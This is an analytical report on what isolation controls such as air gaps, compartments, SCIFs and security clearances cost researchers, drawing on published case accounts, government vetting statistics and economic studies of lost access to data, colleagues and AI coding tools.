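# What isolation controls cost researchers in high-security computing

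## What isolation controls are and where their costs fall

Isolation controls are rules and devices that limit what can pass between a protected system, room or team and the outside world. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have used them for decades, operators of power plants and pipelines use them to keep outsiders away from the machinery, and some governments have taken their civil servants' work computers off the internet. Security specialists now want AI developers to adopt similar measures. The controls are meant to prevent theft, leaks and sabotage, but they also obstruct legitimate work. A researcher has to go through them to get a piece of public software, a colleague's advice or a copy of her own results.

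### What each control blocks

The best-known isolation control is the air gap. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for sensitive US government networks, defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only by hand, under human control (CNSS 2015). An air-gapped network therefore still receives software and data, but somebody has to carry them in. Engineers also use the term more loosely, describing an air gap as "soft" or "partial" when some connection remains. An air gap removes a network path that outside attackers could use, but it protects much less against an employee who already works on the network.

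Because software can carry an attack across the gap, isolated networks often also run only programs that someone has examined and added to an approved-software list. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers who expect to face the most capable states, proposes a strict version. On machines that hold a protected AI model, all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. The draft also forbids interactive coding on those machines, so a researcher can't type a line of code and immediately see what it does.

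A limit on outbound data caps how much can leave, on the assumption that some attack will get through anyway. The same draft calls for hardware that throttles the outgoing line. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 93 days to send, whether the sender is an outsider or an insider. The method works only if the protected file is far larger than anything staff need to send out, as Thiergart and colleagues state, so it does not protect an idea that fits in a paragraph.

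Protecting ideas requires compartments. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people, who may not share it with colleagues outside that group. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the methods behind AI models, treats compartments as the central defence because a bribed or planted employee can then give away only part of the work. Compartments also reduce accidental leaks, since staff can't reveal what they don't know. The experts RAND consulted worried a good deal about staff letting something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk.

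Two-person rules address insider threats. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as at least two authorised people watching and controlling the material at all times, each able to recognise a wrong procedure. That last condition makes the rule hard to staff, because the second person must understand the task and an ordinary guard is not enough. Dual authorisation is a lighter form in which two people approve a command and then return to their own work.

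The last control is the secure room. In the US, the most closely held intelligence is kept in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Bonham and Brown's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes the construction: soundproofed walls that run from the structure below to the structure above, doors with combination locks and alarms, few or no windows, and protection against the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. A SCIF blocks eavesdroppers and keeps careless conversations from being heard in the corridor.

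### One task on two networks

A researcher on an open network can install a public software library by typing one command. A program called a package manager finds the library, works out which other libraries it depends on, then downloads and installs them all, probably without her noticing how much it has done. PyMISP, a small library for exchanging data about security threats, needs at least six other packages, according to *Installing Python Modules on Air-Gapped Hosts* (2017). The researcher then runs her experiment, looks up an error message on the web, tries another version and sends the result to a collaborator.

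Isolation can be reserved for more sensitive projects. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) sorts research projects into tiers. People in the two lowest tiers install software from the internet as usual. From Tier 2 upwards, software has to come through a controlled route, such as a mirror (a local copy of a public software store).

Livermore Computing, the computing centre of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is an example of a site with a fully separate network. It publishes instructions for moving files between its open and classified machines, and the table applies them to the researcher's task.

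| Step | Open network | Livermore's classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to bring files in | None | **Added:** a request form with a computer coordinator's approval, once |
| Gathering the library and its dependencies | Automatic | **Added:** she collects them on an open machine and packs them into one archive |
| Moving them across | None | **Added:** she submits the archive; it typically arrives in 10–15 minutes by one-way link, or within 4 hours by tape |
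| Collecting them | None | **Added:** she logs in on the classified side and looks for the archive, since the one-way link sends no notice of arrival |
| Installing | One command | A command that uses the local files; **added** if a file is missing: another trip |
| Running the experiment | Same | Same |
| Permission to take results out | None | **Added:** approval from a division leader or department head, renewed every year |
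| Review of the results | None | **Added:** a trained classifier inspects the file for secrets |
| Taking them out | Copy the file | **Added:** a further 1–2 hours after review, for text files; images need a special process |

Small rules add steps to file transfers. The transfer server replaces hyphens in file names with underscores, but Python's installer needs those hyphens to read a package's name and version. This is one reason to pack the files into an archive first. The server also refuses direct connections from off site, even over an encrypted link into the laboratory's network. A researcher whose office has no classified connection has to go to a shared one, which Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites* places in Building 453.

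The table also assumes that the installation works. In *Running python on air-gapped systems*, Ahmed describes a case where it didn't. He was analysing restricted US Defense Department data on a university cluster with no internet access, where the newest Python available was too old for modern language-processing libraries. A colleague spent hours with the IT staff arranging a way to send in a complete Python installation. Simple packages then worked, but scientific ones failed. Ahmed sent in the source code instead, and that failed too. The cause was that the archiving program had copied shortcuts in the file system without the files they pointed to, and adding one option to one command fixed it.

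kriyanshii, an engineer at India's space agency, recalls similar trouble in *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*. Builds succeeded on one machine and failed silently on a nearly identical one, and the team spent a surprising amount of time tracing dependencies instead of writing code. But kriyanshii says the team also learned what its software contained and pinned its versions, which made results easier to reproduce. Some of that work would have been worth doing even on an open network.

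At Livermore, whenever a user installs a Python package on the open network, a shared server keeps a copy, and about every weekday morning the laboratory copies the whole store to the classified side. This removes nearly all the labour of bringing packages in, though results still leave by the slow route. A researcher who needs a new package now waits until the next morning, or until Monday if she needs it on a Friday afternoon, which is longer than the quarter of an hour the one-way link takes.

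### Five kinds of cost

*Time spent on procedure* is the time it takes to fill in the form, pack the archive and log in on the other side. It is the easiest cost to observe because anyone can record it with a stopwatch.

*Waiting* covers the hours until a tape arrives or a classifier gets to the file. A researcher can fill some of them with other work, so she usually loses less productive time to an hour of waiting than to an hour of procedure. She loses more when each result determines what to try next, because she can't do useful work on that problem in the meantime.

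*Missing tools and information* leave hardly any record. Examples include Ahmed's obsolete Python and the web search that the researcher can't make from the classified machine. At the stricter levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, developers may not use AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems. Compartments also keep researchers from learning what their colleagues know, so someone may spend a month on an approach that a nearby colleague has already tried and abandoned, without either finding out. According to the RAND study, AI research is particularly awkward to divide into compartments because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

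Another cost is *difficulty in hiring and keeping people*. *Reimagining the SCIF Life*, from INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, argues that the culture around devices makes it nearly impossible to work in a SCIF with a pacemaker or a hearing aid. *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warns that intelligence agencies need better tools and more flexible workplaces to compete for talent. Both organisations are arguing for reform. Their arguments are plausible, but an employer would need figures on refused offers and resignations to measure this cost.

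The fifth kind is *buildings and equipment*. An organisation with two networks buys many things twice, and a secure room costs more to set up than an office. According to Bonham and Brown, every item that goes into a SCIF during construction, down to bags of screws, needs inspection or prior approval and then secure storage. MITRE expects savings from moving people out, since fewer occupants mean less demand for new or larger facilities.

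Isolation controls take up staff time and delay projects, and the two have to be counted separately. At a site where every file comes by tape, an installation might fail six times, each time because a different file is missing. If each transfer takes four hours and two fit into a working day, the experiment starts three days late, though the researcher may have spent only ten minutes on each transfer, an hour in all. An engineer who escorts a repair technician around a secure room for a whole day loses eight hours, but the project is delayed only if somebody was waiting for her work. The time a procedure takes is multiplied by the number of staff who follow it, while delays add up only along the chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. A manager who looks only at timesheets will miss most of these delays.

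### Why the evidence is thin

Organisations that isolate their researchers also tend to publish little about how they work, but the US government releases some spending totals. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018) put the cost to government of the classification system at more than $18.39 billion a year. That estimate covers spending on protection and doesn't account for experiments that were never run. Even as a measure of spending, it should be treated with caution. An earlier estimate put the cost to government and industry together at $9.85 billion, but *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) pointed out that secrecy hid part of the cost. The Information Security Oversight Office, which collects the figures, conceded in its *Security Classification Update FY18* that modernising its data collection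 would take several years.

Officials have had little reason to examine the costs of isolation controls more closely. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter from the 1997 report of a US commission on government secrecy, found that people who classify documents give less weight to the costs of classification than to its benefits.

Research output is also hard to measure anywhere, and counting papers is useless where staff may not publish. When Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Moving to the Unclassified*, advised intelligence agencies on letting people work outside secure buildings, they had to recommend that the agencies provide tools for judging employees' performance off site. Expert opinion only partly fills the gap. The workshop behind the RAND study of AI methods had 20 participants, one of whom had expertise in AI research, and its worksheets asked them to rate attacks and defences.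 The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures cost a great deal but disagreed about whether the protection justified it. Their opinions are useful evidence of what is in dispute, but they can't be used to estimate the percentage of productivity lost.

First-hand accounts such as Ahmed's are biased toward failures, because an engineer whose installation worked the first time has little reason to write about it. Comparing a classified laboratory with a university department doesn't separate the effect of isolation from other differences, since the laboratory may also have older equipment, slower purchasing, fewer eligible staff and different problems to solve. The same difficulty appears in Ahmed's case. His cluster had an obsolete version of Python, but an administrator could have carried in a newer one despite the air gap. Whether he lost days to isolation or to neglect depends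 on how often administrators neglect updates when each one has to be carried across the barrier by hand, which can't be determined from one cluster in Tennessee.

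## Adding up the time a classified workplace takes

Any employer with a SCIF can measure how much of the day its procedures take. An auditor follows a sample of staff for a week or two, times each step the procedures require, and multiplies its length by the number of times it occurs. She counts only the time beyond what an ordinary office would require, since people everywhere log in and wait for meetings to start.

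### A day in the room

An analyst arriving at a SCIF leaves her phone in a locker, goes through a locked and alarmed door, and logs in to a separate computer for each network she uses. If her child's school calls, she doesn't find out until she next goes outside. INSA asks for lockers that staff can reach during breaks, soundproof booths with open phone lines, and unclassified email at desks, which suggests that most sites don't already have them.

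INSA didn't time any of this. *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Nolan, 2018) gives a figure for one small part of the day. Nolan studied the National Counterterrorism Center while working there as a CIA analyst and interviewed 20 colleagues in 2010. One complained of wasting 15 minutes trying to get a secure video call to work, when half the participants turned out to be in the same building.

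The table below shows a hypothetical day. Every time and frequency in it is an assumption except those 15 minutes, and an auditor would replace the assumptions with her own measurements.

| Step | Extra time | How often | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the entrance and locking away or collecting the phone | 2 min | 8 times (arriving, leaving and three trips out) | 16 |
| Logging in to two additional computers | 4 min each | Once | 8 |
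| Unlocking them again after a trip out | 1 min each | 3 times | 6 |
| Changing computers to look something up on the internet | 1.5 min | 10 times | 15 |
| Starting a secure video call | 15 min | Once a week | 3 |
| Escorting an uncleared visitor | 8 hours | Once a month, shared among 12 colleagues | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **50** |

Fifty minutes is about a tenth of an eight-hour day. The total depends heavily on how long it takes to get through the entrance. If people queue at the lockers and each passage takes five minutes, it rises to 74 minutes. A phone booth inside the building that spared the analyst two of her three trips would save her 12 minutes, including the logins she avoids. Escort duty takes a whole day from the person who does it but hardly changes the average, so an auditor who relied on complaints would probably rank it above the delays at the entrance, when it should rank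 below them.

An average also hides people who find it much harder to get in. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes visits to 22 SCIFs at nine facilities. The auditors found doors and workspaces that disabled staff couldn't easily use, awkward electronic locks and missing tactile signs. They chose the sites to cover different agencies and uses, so the visits can't show how common each problem is. Medical devices cause a separate delay because registration rules vary between agencies and even between buildings. According to INSA, some employees may turn down a visit to another site to avoid the process.

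Some controls slow the work without adding a separate step that can be timed. Nolan couldn't bring a recorder, phone or laptop into the building, so she took interview notes by hand and got exact quotations only when a colleague was willing to wait or repeat the words. A time study would count an hour's interview as an hour, even though it yielded less than a recorded one. INSA says researchers persistently need to move data from unclassified to secure networks, and that differing obstacles at companies and agencies make this inefficient. It gives no times, but the gap between Livermore's one-way link and its tapes suggests how much transfer time depends on the equipment.

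The audit should also record travel. Officers and contractors can usually work only in one particular SCIF, which depends on their job or contract, according to Federal News Network, so an employee may have to commute across Washington to reach it. The commute comes out of her own time, so the auditor should keep it separate from the 50 minutes, but it may eventually lead her to resign. Some people can work far from their colleagues and still use a secure room. In *The Solitary Intelligence Officer*, Mohr (2025) describes three years as an analyst in Colorado on a team based in Washington. He calls this secure remote work, distinguishes it from telework at home, and thinks it can work. This is one person's account of his own job, but it shows that an agency can relax the rule about which room someone uses without allowing classified work at home.

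### Slow computers and isolated computers

Staff in secure buildings often complain about their computers, but isolation isn't always the cause. Ten-year-old machines could draw the same complaints on an open network. INSA wants employees to have technology at least as good as what they have at home, with hardware and collaboration tools similar to those that companies use. Much of that is a request for a bigger equipment budget.

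One way to separate delays caused by old hardware from those caused by isolation is to ask which would remain if the employer replaced every computer. A laptop that takes ten minutes to start would no longer be a problem, but the analyst would still have to change machines to use the internet and move her files between networks. An auditor can estimate how much time isolation adds by timing the same few tasks on machines of the same age and model on the open and classified networks at one site. A survey of computer satisfaction should also ask about each network separately, because a single score for "your IT" combines old hardware, poor support and isolation, and a manager can't tell from it which one to fix.

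The comparison still leaves some cases unclear, because isolation can itself slow replacement. If every new device needs security approval, staff will keep old ones longer. The auditor can estimate this delay by recording how long approved equipment waits for a security check rather than for funding.

Some of the confusion new staff face comes from ordinary bureaucracy. Nolan's colleagues struggled to find the right form or buy a plane ticket, partly because the counterterrorism center had adopted many of the CIA's procedures. Her managers told her not to expect to finish a classified paper for months, perhaps a year. Secrecy makes such procedures harder to learn because nobody can study them before arriving. But learning to be an analyst takes time anywhere, so not all of the first year's delay is due to the SCIF.

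### Waiting for a clearance

A new employee needs a security clearance before she can do any of this work. Her employer collects and submits her details (initiation), investigators check her background, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of US government background investigations.

The latest figures for all agencies come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports DCSA's figures for defence contractors.

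| Cases | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| All agencies, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 (projected) | 146 days | 82 days |
| Target for all agencies | 75 days | 40 days |
| Contractors, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days |

The Council's categories are slightly broader than the column headings, since some "high risk" posts need no Top Secret clearance. The agency-wide averages also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which matters more. For investigations alone, the Council reports averages with and without those cases. In April–June 2026, the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations took 67 days on average, while all of them took 82, which is 22% longer. The gap between 146 and 243 days is much larger, so contractors probably do wait longer, unless the slowest cases raise the average for adjudication far more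 than for investigation. An employer should plan with the all-case figure because it can't know in advance whether its hire will be in the slowest tenth.

The wait for a Top Secret clearance has shortened recently. In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, Czyz (2026) put it at 206 days in early 2025, when the goal was 114. The Council's chart shows a peak of 220 days that summer. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable, however. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 86% of the timeliness data analysed for a sample of agencies were inaccurate, mostly because the waits had been calculated incorrectly. Much of the data published for 2020–2024 understated the waits. Officials say they corrected the method from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so part of the apparent increase up to that year may be due to the change in method.

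Artificial intelligence may speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official on using it for small decisions that then go to a human. By the agency's own figures, a Top Secret investigation for a contractor still takes 97 days on average. Even if investigations took no time, contractors would wait almost five months for the other two stages, including 126 days for adjudication.

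Many people can start work before their investigation is finished, if the agency makes a favorable preliminary determination based on fingerprints and a few quick checks. For high-risk posts, this preliminary determination took 24 days on average in April–June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% of workers needn't wait for a final decision. That figure covers everyone the government vets, including people in low-risk jobs who will never enter a SCIF, and only about half the agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. A new SCIF employee who starts this way may have only unclassified tasks to do. Even after her clearance arrives, she may have to wait for access to particular systems, which Nolan says could take up to six months.

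How much output is lost during the wait depends on how useful those unclassified tasks are. Suppose a contractor puts a researcher on the payroll at the start of the 243 days, and her work during the wait is worth half her normal output. The firm then loses about four months of output. If she stays four years, that is 8% of her time there, nearly as much as the 50 minutes a day in the invented example. If she leaves after two years, it is 17%. A site with high turnover has this loss more often, so an employer that wants to reduce it should look at why people leave.

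If the employer doesn't hire her until the clearance comes through, it pays no salary for idle time, but the post stays empty and she can accept another offer. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes such a queue at the US cybersecurity agency, which was trying to rebuild its workforce. To estimate what a queue like this costs, an agency would need to know how many candidates give up. The Council says that many qualified candidates have given up because of the vetting process, but it gives no count.

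### Waiting for a room

A company new to classified work also needs a SCIF, which an accrediting official has to inspect and certify as meeting the national standards. The consultancy Plante Moran says in *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) that building and accrediting one can take several years, and that firms may have to invest millions of dollars before they know whether they have won the work. Plante Moran may be trying to attract contractors as clients, so those figures deserve some caution. MITRE, which has less commercial interest in the matter, estimated in 2020 that SCIF space costs roughly twice as much per square foot as ordinary office space.

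A small firm without a SCIF can't read a classified request for proposals, let alone bid on it, and it can't easily get a SCIF accredited until it has a contract. Small firms in this position usually end up working as subcontractors for a larger company that already has a SCIF. The Pentagon has accepted that this is a problem. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports a plan for about 50 transportable SCIFs that officials could send wherever firms need them. That is a small number compared with the more than 13,000 industry organisations that the government's vetting system is meant to serve, though many of those already have access to a SCIF and some don't need one.

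INSA has also pushed for agencies to certify shared SCIFs, so that employees of different organisations can use whichever is closest. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets SCIF policy, rejected the idea in a 2020 report, according to Federal News Network. ODNI argued that each contract involves different information, so safeguards that suit one agency may be too weak for another. It said that meeting everyone's requirements in one building would be prohibitively expensive, and that the change would conflict with several laws and regulations. ODNI also thought that existing rules already made the most of reciprocal use between agencies.

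ODNI's security objection is reasonable, but its claim about existing use is harder to check. GAO found that the government-wide database of SCIFs was incomplete, and an agency can't show that it is making full use of its secure rooms if nobody has a full list of them. A single employer can easily check its own use by counting occupied desks every hour for a month. If a third of the desks are always empty, it has a scheduling problem and doesn't need another building.

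### How much work could leave

Having people work outside the SCIF whenever they don't need to be in it would save the most time. For a 2018 RAND study, Weinbaum and colleagues reviewed research on telework, looked at seven federal agencies whose staff worked outside government buildings, and interviewed people inside the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They found no law that stopped intelligence agencies from doing unclassified work elsewhere. The obstacles were the agencies' own policies, technology and habits. Agencies would have to make many ordinary tools, such as group chat and shared calendars, available on unclassified systems before staff could use them from outside.

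Agencies would have to pay for remote log-on, collaboration tools and ways to transfer files. In return, they might need fewer clearances and keep more of their staff. Weinbaum and colleagues did not promise savings, and concluded that agencies might do better to decide on operational grounds, such as keeping work going during an emergency.

MITRE made a stronger case in November 2020, during the pandemic. Its paper offers recommendations based on the pandemic and earlier studies, with no experiment of its own. In May 2020, it reports, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, ordered supervisors to find unclassified projects for every employee, amounting to 20% of the working schedule. The order shows what one director thought feasible in a crisis, but not how much those projects were worth compared with the work they replaced.

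MITRE expected such changes to save money on facilities. Five people who each spend one day a week outside need only four desks, provided they stay out on different days and don't mind sharing. An agency that keeps all five desks saves nothing on space and still has to buy five laptops and run a second set of services.

Much of the work done in SCIFs may be there only because the files are stored on classified systems. MITRE says that agencies mix unclassified material with classified material on the same systems and recommends extracting it. For each job in the sample, the auditor should therefore also note whether the material is itself secret or is just stored with secret material. This separates time lost to protecting secrets from time lost to poor filing, as when someone goes through the same procedures to write a training schedule.

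### What employers pay to fill the seats

INSA's 2023 paper proposes extra pay for people who spend at least 75% of the month in a SCIF, modeled on a 25% salary bonus. For a team of 40 on equal salaries, that would cost as much as ten more salaries. The council of INSA members that wrote the paper drew on remarks from a forum and didn't explain how it arrived at 25%, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess at what would make the job attractive.

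It is hard to measure how many candidates SCIF working conditions deter, apparently because lower pay deters them too. A SCIF manager told the forum that it was very hard to attract people who could work from home elsewhere, avoid the restrictions on their private lives and earn much more. Larry Hanauer, then INSA's policy chief, told Federal News Network that technology firms could hire the same people immediately for twice the salary. To separate the effect of pay from that of working conditions, an employer could compare SCIF and non-SCIF vacancies at the same salary in the same city, and ask everyone who refuses an offer for their main reason.

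An employer also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If a retention bonus works, fewer people leave and the cost of replacing them falls, so a budget that includes the full bonus should not also assume the old rate of turnover. The budget still has to include the 50 minutes a day, because analysts who receive the bonus still queue at the lockers.

### Claims of higher productivity outside

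Several organisations concluded from the pandemic that people got more done when they worked outside the SCIF. INSA reports increased productivity and high morale. *The Future of the IC Workforce* (2021), published by INSA's sister foundation, INSF, ends with a quote from Andy Maner, chief executive of the contractor Avantus Federal, who says of virtual work that "we are more effective with it." Neither paper gives a measurement. Avantus Federal was a partner in the video series the INSF paper is based on, and contractors have an interest in rules that let them recruit more widely and operate with fewer secure desks.

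Maner may be right about his own firm, but the people who went home in 2020 did different work from the people who stayed. Managers sent home the tasks that could be done outside the secure facility, such as business planning and open-source research, and those may be easier to do quickly anywhere. A firm's income isn't reliable evidence of its output either, because a pandemic relief law let agencies pay contractors who couldn't get into a SCIF at all. Kin Moy, another speaker in the same series, who was then running the State Department's intelligence bureau, supported telework but said that people could be most productive in the office.

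A fair comparison would have similar people do the same unclassified tasks, randomly assign them to days inside and outside the classified workplace, and check the quality of what they finish. Even then, the results would not cover classified work, because nobody could take it outside for the test.

Defenders of the SCIF add that the line between classified and unclassified work can be unclear. Eliahu Niewood of MITRE, who told the INSF series that innovation was faster in unclassified spaces, also warned that the questions an analyst asks about public data can make her work classified. For example, an intelligence agency's choice of which bridges to study may be sensitive, although a list of bridges is harmless. If she worked at home, a foreign service might find her network easier to break into, and no colleague would be nearby to notice the mistake. Technology has somewhat expanded what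 staff can do remotely, and the Air Force has tested remote access to information up to Secret. But SCIFs exist to protect compartmented intelligence, which is more sensitive, and US rules allow staff to store and process it only in an accredited facility.

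## Estimating the research lost through isolation

A researcher may never run an experiment because she lacks a tool, or never have an idea because she missed a paper. A time audit can't detect these losses. To measure losses of this kind, economists look for events that changed access to data, colleagues or tools for some researchers but not for similar ones, then compare how the two groups' output changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' output would have changed in the same way without the event. Economists have applied it to secure data rooms, a world war, a blocked search engine and AI tools, and each result needs some adapting before it applies to an isolated network.

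Several of these studies measure the percentage gain from better access. Estimating the loss from isolation partly involves converting that figure, because the same change in output is a smaller percentage when measured from the higher level. If a tool raises output by a fraction g, removing it lowers output by g ÷ (1 + g), provided people return to their earlier level of output. Removing a tool that adds 50% therefore lowers output by a third.

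### Secure data rooms

The US Census Bureau lets economists analyse confidential records on firms and people, but only in secure rooms. These have controlled doors, cameras and a Census employee on site, and the data stay on the bureau's servers. Researchers must get their project approved, pass a security check and swear an oath of confidentiality, and officials review their results before any leave the room. At first researchers also had to travel to the bureau's headquarters near Washington, but between 1994 and 2019 the bureau and its partners set up 31 rooms around the country.

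Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, followed 10,060 economists who mostly work with data. They compared economists' publications before and after a room for using confidential data opened at their university with those of similar economists who had no room on campus. Papers using the confidential data more than doubled. Output in leading journals rose by 0.023 papers per economist a year, an 18% increase on the average of 0.126. The standard error is 0.008, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 31%. Output hadn't been rising before the rooms opened, and theorists, who had little use for the data, gained nothing.

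Few of these economists went into the room, and only about 4% published anything based on the data. The additional papers that used the data amount to 0.006 per economist a year, which would be a quarter of the total gain even if all of them appeared in leading journals. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded all the direct users, the gain shrank by only about a fifth. The rest came from people who cited research done in the rooms or had colleagues who worked there, apparently because they picked up new questions and methods. A compartment would prevent most of that, since the people inside couldn't tell anyone what they had found.

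The study compares a secure room on campus with one in another city. Everyone faced the same approval process, monitoring and review, so the 18% estimates the loss from distance and excludes any loss from those controls. Use of the data falls by more than half at just 50 miles, and several administrators said in interviews that a one-hour commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. Peter Klenow of Stanford co-wrote a much-cited paper on how badly economies allocate capital and labour. He doubted that he would have started it without a co-author at Berkeley, about 40 miles away, which had the nearest room. When Stanford got its own room in 2010, his colleague Nick Bloom called the trips to Berkeley "an immense waste of time."

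Researchers with grants send assistants into the secure room, while those without outside funding seldom use a room more than five miles away. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) found that most users are established researchers at prestigious institutions, so an employer that applies the average loss to its own staff will probably underestimate the loss to junior researchers. Some economists also change their research question. One interviewee asked whether slightly better data were worth a nine-month wait, and others thought the hurdles had pushed people towards foreign records, which are easier to get. A count of papers would miss this loss, because an economist who switches to German data still publishes.

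### Losing touch with outside research

The First World War divided the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, international conferences stopped or admitted only one camp, and after the war Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to estimate what scientists lose when they can't follow the best work elsewhere. They first showed that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work and weren't just refusing to cite an enemy.

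The comparison works because some fields had depended on foreign research much more than others. In the United States, biochemists had built on leading work from the other camp, while biologists had built on leading work from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who depended on the top 3% or 5%, and the most productive scientists lost far more papers than the rest.

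Iaria and colleagues tested whether other obvious wartime disruptions explained the result. It held when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work, and when they allowed for separate changes over time in each field within each camp. Scientists who had relied on foreign research didn't die at a higher rate either. Those who relied on foreign research from their own side of the war also published less, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The 30% figure illustrates the effect for one pair of fields in one country, and is not an average for science.

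Researchers in most isolated laboratories are better off than the biochemists. A weapons physicist can read a new paper on an open machine the day it appears, even if she has to carry a copy to the high side. For her, the 30% figure is close to a worst case. The figure fits better where the leading work is secret and happens in another organisation, because researchers then have no paper to carry in.

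Milder barriers leave knowledge available but make it harder to find. China unexpectedly blocked Google in 2014, and Zheng and Wang compared patents from China with matched patents from nearby regions that were presumably unaffected. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021), inventors in China then drew less on knowledge far from their own fields. The effect was stronger in technologies close to basic science and weaker for inventors with many collaborators. These results concern the direction of research and can't be converted into a percentage of output lost.

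Working without Google is similar to working on an air-gapped network with an internet terminal across the room. The researcher can still look things up, but each search takes more effort, so she probably makes fewer speculative ones. Colleagues partly make up for this by telling her about work she would otherwise miss. If her employer also puts her in a small compartment, she has fewer colleagues to ask, and the two controls together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

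### Working without AI tools

An air-gapped network can't reach AI models that run on a vendor's computers. The first evidence on what programmers lose without them came from Italy, which banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people started using tools to bypass the block.

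A year later, the same two economists revised the 50% figure using data on more than 36,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reported that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. This paper supersedes the earlier one. The episode is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT in early 2023 answered questions in a chat window and couldn't work through a program by itself.

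Randomised trials give firmer evidence for tools of the same period. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which randomly assigned 4,867 developers to work with or without an assistant that suggested the next lines of code. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was about 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the public code of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% figure reflects how much developers actually used the tools, and includes those who barely used them.

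Current tools do much more, and two studies from 2026 measure their effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for approval. By April 2026 the average rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, so the study compared each developer who took up the tools with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Its main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times what they would have without the tools. About 12% of extra output came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with practice.

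The 1.46 figure is uncertain, partly because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and productive people may use them more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also consider the company a best case, because it set no limit on AI spending and encouraged everyone to experiment. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so a laboratory that mostly maintains old programs would lose less by going without AI.

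The extra pull requests also doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. But a high-security site that requires a person to review every change couldn't have relieved its reviewers this way, so its gain from AI would probably have been smaller.

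*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier. Commits, which are small recorded changes to a program, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. Releases rose by only 30%. Four app marketplaces also had more new apps but no increase in total use.

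The effect on releases varies widely by tool. Among agents that work alongside the developer, it was 29% for Claude Code (standard error 6 points) but close to zero for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the tools or their users account for the difference. People may also adopt a tool just as they get busy. To check for this, the team looked at two products without AI. Subscribers to one showed no lasting rise in commits, while commits by users of the other rose 23%, well short of the rise with AI agents but not negligible.

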